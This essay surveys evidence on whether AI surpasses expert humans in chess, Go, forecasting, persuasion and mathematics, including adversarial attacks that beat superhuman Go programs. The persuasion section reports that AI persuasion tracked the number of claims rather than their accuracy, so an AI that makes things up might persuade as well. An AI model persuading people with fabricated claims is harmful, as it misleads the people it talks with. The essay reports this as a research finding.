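Chess programs took about thirty years to get from a modest amateur level to the top of the human range. Mac Hack, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began playing in tournaments against amateurs in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2016 the program Komodo had a rating 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. That year it played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest grandmasters. Komodo had a different handicap in each game, such as starting without a pawn or giving Nakamura several free moves. It drew three of the games and won the fourth.

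In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They think people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk disagree, because a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, chess probably has more room for improvement beyond the human level than walking or recognising faces, so it isn't typical of everything people do. But designing drugs and computer chips didn't matter for our ancestors' survival either, and large returns to intelligence would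 be most important in tasks like those.

Chess left a lot of room for improvement beyond the best humans, but not an unlimited amount. How much a further improvement raises a program's score depends on the opponent. The first 476 rating points above Carlsen raise the expected score against him from 50% to 94%, while another 476 would raise it only to 99.6%. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, which would limit gains in a different way when programs play each other. A new version that never loses to the old one but wins only one game in ten scores 55% and gains 35 points. If doubling a program's computation adds fewer points than it used to, the reason may be that its opponents make few mistakes it can exploit.

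Go programs improved much faster once they reached the top of the human range. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. This would be very surprising if the best human players already played almost as well as any mind could, but we would expect it if the human level is a barrier only for systems that learn from people, or not a barrier at all.

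### Flaws that remain in superhuman systems

A program can be far better than any person and still make mistakes that a person would avoid. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its main strategy, the *cyclic attack*, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo ran up to ten million steps of search before each move. The team's Go expert learned to carry it out without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

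KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these attacks to the program's training. This made the attack harder but didn't stop it. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the version of December 2023. After the developer added more positions, another attacker won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, even though KataGo ran 16 times as much search per move in that test. People find these positions easy to play correctly.

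Anyone who judged KataGo by these games alone would rank it below a good amateur, but it would beat every professional in ordinary games. So we can't judge a Go player's overall strength by its worst mistakes, just as we can't judge human thought by the Linda problem.

How often KataGo loses because of this flaw depends on how many of its opponents know how to exploit it. Suppose one opponent in a hundred knows the attack and wins 56% of games with it, while nobody else ever wins. KataGo then loses about one game in 180. If every opponent knows the attack, it loses more than half. A superhuman system might therefore do extremely well for years and then fail badly against someone who looks for its weaknesses. The attack also shows that some errors don't come from a shortage of computation, because millions of steps of search did not prevent this one.

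Language models have flaws that are more like ours. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini and colleagues tested several families of models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, such as how far to revise a probability, large and advanced models often gave the rational answer. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, the more advanced models answered more like people. Models that learn from human writing therefore seem to lose some human biases and acquire others as they improve. Some of these biases may not be errors. For example, a model that prefers a guaranteed $50 to a bet worth $60 on average may simply be cautious.

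### Forecasting

The evidence supported Narayanan and Kapoor when they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027.

Its next tournament was much closer than any before it. Metaculus asked ten professionals and 173 AI systems, or bots, about events that would happen between January and May 2026. It then combined the forecasts of the professionals into one team forecast, did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions, and compared the two teams on 99 questions. A negative score means that the bots were less accurate:

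| Tournament | Questions | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots had almost closed the gap in a year, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

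Adding bots stopped helping very early. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Beyond ten, the team forecast got worse because each added bot was weaker than those already in the team. More AI systems therefore don't always produce a better answer, although using identical copies of the best system would at least avoid adding weaker members.

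ForecastBench compares AI with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters led on every part of the test in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Those questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas the others concern data series such as share prices, where a computer has an advantage.

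The Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was especially about teams.

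Good Judgment also suspected the machines of copying market prices. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, had been shown the prices along with the questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026) then compared each forecaster on ForecastBench with the market price it had received. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. Dominus used a stricter standard than the usual 5% threshold because, with 527 tests, about 26 forecasters would appear to beat the price by luck alone. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to meeting that standard.

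If neither the best people nor the best machines can improve on the market price, its error may already be close to the irreducible minimum. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is little room to improve, at least on a whole market of forecasters. But a forecaster with a small real advantage might also fail Dominus's strict test, because detecting one takes hundreds of questions.

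On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the spring cup, the AI company Preseen had come third. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes results like these as "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons. Whether a bot or a person wins also depends on how many of each enter. If 80 bots and 20 people of equal skill took part, a bot would win four times out of five.

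These results don't refute the prediction so far. AI has matched superforecasters who worked mostly alone, come close to a team of professionals, and won a contest among individuals that covered many subjects besides geopolitics. In none of these results did it meaningfully outperform a trained team with simple tools. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, called the prediction falsified or soon to be. It was too early to call it falsified, but it may be falsified soon. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to publish a book expanding their essay in 2027, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. By then, the Forecasting Research Institute should have results from a new round with superforecasters.

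The speed at which the bots caught up suggests that people could have done better by reading more. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. Telling the Future reports that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. The author thinks that machines generally have worse judgement than people, but that people often use judgement only because a full analysis would take too long. If so, some of the error that looked irreducible came from lack of time.

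Differences among people also suggest that skill matters in forecasting. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

All of these tests measure forecasts of what will happen within months, while a strategist wants to know what would happen *if* she took a given action, perhaps many years from now. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, according to experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, AI is still worse than top superforecasters at such conditional questions. Nobody has yet shown how well it forecasts over decades. The Institute plans to study cause and effect with a computer game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Barak and Edelman's claim that greater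 skill helps less over longer periods therefore remains largely untested for AI.

### Persuasion

Persuasion provides stronger evidence that it is possible to do better than the best people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked with an AI model about something unrelated.

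The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising company, and half of them had at least about 10,000 such conversations behind them. The results, in points on the scale, were as follows:

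| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Elite debaters were 3.6 points ahead of ordinary people, and AI was another 4.6 points ahead of the debaters, so the gap between AI and the best humans was larger than the gap between experts and ordinary adults. These are averages, but none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

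Coaching didn't make debaters as persuasive as the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Without those limits, AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. AI could also present far more arguments, making about 37 factual claims per conversation compared with about 12 under the limits. But in this task it did not seem to find better arguments than an expert using the same number of words.

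The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that continued, AI would need about 74 claims for another 2.6 points and about 148 for the 2.6 after that, and people might stop reading first. Persuasion therefore has considerable headroom above the best humans, but diminishing returns to the amount of information. (Accuracy mattered less. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the number of claims of any kind, so an AI that makes things up might persuade just as well.)

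In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years.

This still doesn't quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Giving away a few pence makes the donor slightly poorer, but many people are happy to help children at that price. A better test would involve something people would clearly regret, which researchers could hardly ask them to do. But the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, now looks wrong for written conversations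 between strangers. These experiments didn't test speech, face-to-face meetings or persuasion by someone the listener already trusts.

### Mathematics

The clearest cases of machines doing what no person had done are in mathematics, but several claims there need careful reading. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". *AI and Math State of the Art* explains that "open" on his site means only that he hasn't seen a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in already published papers, which was useful but didn't add to human knowledge.

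The results of 2026 are different in kind because they include work on problems that people had not solved. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, presents a selection of results that each solve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. Models' scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have also risen steeply, but its extremely difficult problems have known answers, so open problems are better evidence of how far machines have gone beyond people.

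The most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that speeds can grow this way. The company also published a version in Lean, a computer language for proofs in which a program checks every step.

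A Lean proof removes most doubts about the logic, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, while *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) was more cautious. When OpenAI made its announcement, nobody outside the company had verified the proof, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

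There is also a dispute about which problem the system solved. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have proved two of the Clay Institute's official statements, with a proof that uses an external force acting on the fluid. Many mathematicians regard a fluid with no outside force as the real problem. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have solved that version in November with the help of AI, but had not yet released a numerical calculation that their proof depends on. On the same day, Alpöge claimed to have a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the million-dollar problems, which other mathematicians have begun to check but have not yet confirmed.

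### Better thought or more computation

Even if all of these proofs are correct, we can't tell from them whether the machines think better than mathematicians or just do more thinking. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That comes to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, a person writing 10,000 words a day would need more than 26,000 years to write that much.

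Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reported that a mathematician had compared the feat to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison may also fit because Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. But computation alone can't fully explain the mathematical result, because the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with their length that even 10,000 agents searching at random would get nowhere. The agents needed good judgement about which ideas to try, even if no single agent had better judgement than an expert.

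The ten results from August point more towards quality. According to Willison (2026), who writes about programming and AI, OpenAI said that the main question in each case had seen no progress for at least a decade, and that each result took less than $2,000 of computation at its usual prices. A week of a mathematician's time costs about that much. But Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, each solution really cost closer to $100,000.

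Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving an older model the same 10,000 agents and the same 88 hours. If it solves the problem, the problem mainly needed more attempts. If it fails while a newer model succeeds repeatedly, the improvement between the two models crossed a threshold. Without such a test, the mathematical results of 2026 show that valuable discoveries lay just beyond what people had managed, but not how much more intelligence, as distinct from effort, it took to reach them.

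Whether the gains come from more computation or better thinking matters for predicting the next step. If they come from more computation, they should grow with hardware and spending, and stop when these do. If they come from better thinking, a more capable model could bring further gains at the same cost. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what machines will be able to do, since AI that persuades voters by typing faster can still decide an election.

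Astral Codex Ten notes that top forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's problems in 2026. One surprise at these odds is weak evidence against their methods, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests that their usual methods work poorly for predicting it.

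### From performance to results

Winning a contest or solving a problem is useful only if it changes something people care about. Forecasting can do this by making money. The Hindustan Times reported that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million, almost 16 doublings, in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, grew a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi by 6% between June and September.

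The first figure shows how a forecasting advantage can compound, but it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and newspapers rarely cover people who lost their $35. A small account can also profit from mistakes in markets so small that a large bet would move the price. The second figure is therefore probably a better guide to what a company could earn, though three months is still too short to rule out luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, but notes that this could also be luck. Any such advantage should shrink as rivals buy similar systems.

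The advantage in persuasion also fades because people forget or change their minds again. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants five to ten months later, AI's average effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. The donation experiment found no detectable effect on a new decision after about four and a half months. A politician who wanted a lasting change would have to reach the same people repeatedly, and would be limited by their attention, since few voters outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes exchanging messages about policy.

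Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity far more than it had increased the number of software releases. A programmer can write code much faster with AI, but somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade a customer to use it.

We can estimate the size of the bottleneck from such a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company writes code 2.5 times as fast as before but releases software only 1.25 times as fast. If nothing else about its work has changed, the bottleneck formula implies that writing code originally took a third of the time needed for a release. Infinitely fast coding would make releases only 1.5 times as fast as they were originally.

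The same gap could have other causes. Programmers may use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write before because it was worth little. Or they may put more improvements into each release, in which case counting releases understates the benefit. To find out whether the problem is slow reviewing and testing or low-value code, a company could use AI to speed up those steps too. Releases should then increase sharply if those steps were holding them back, and hardly at all if the extra code wasn't worth releasing.
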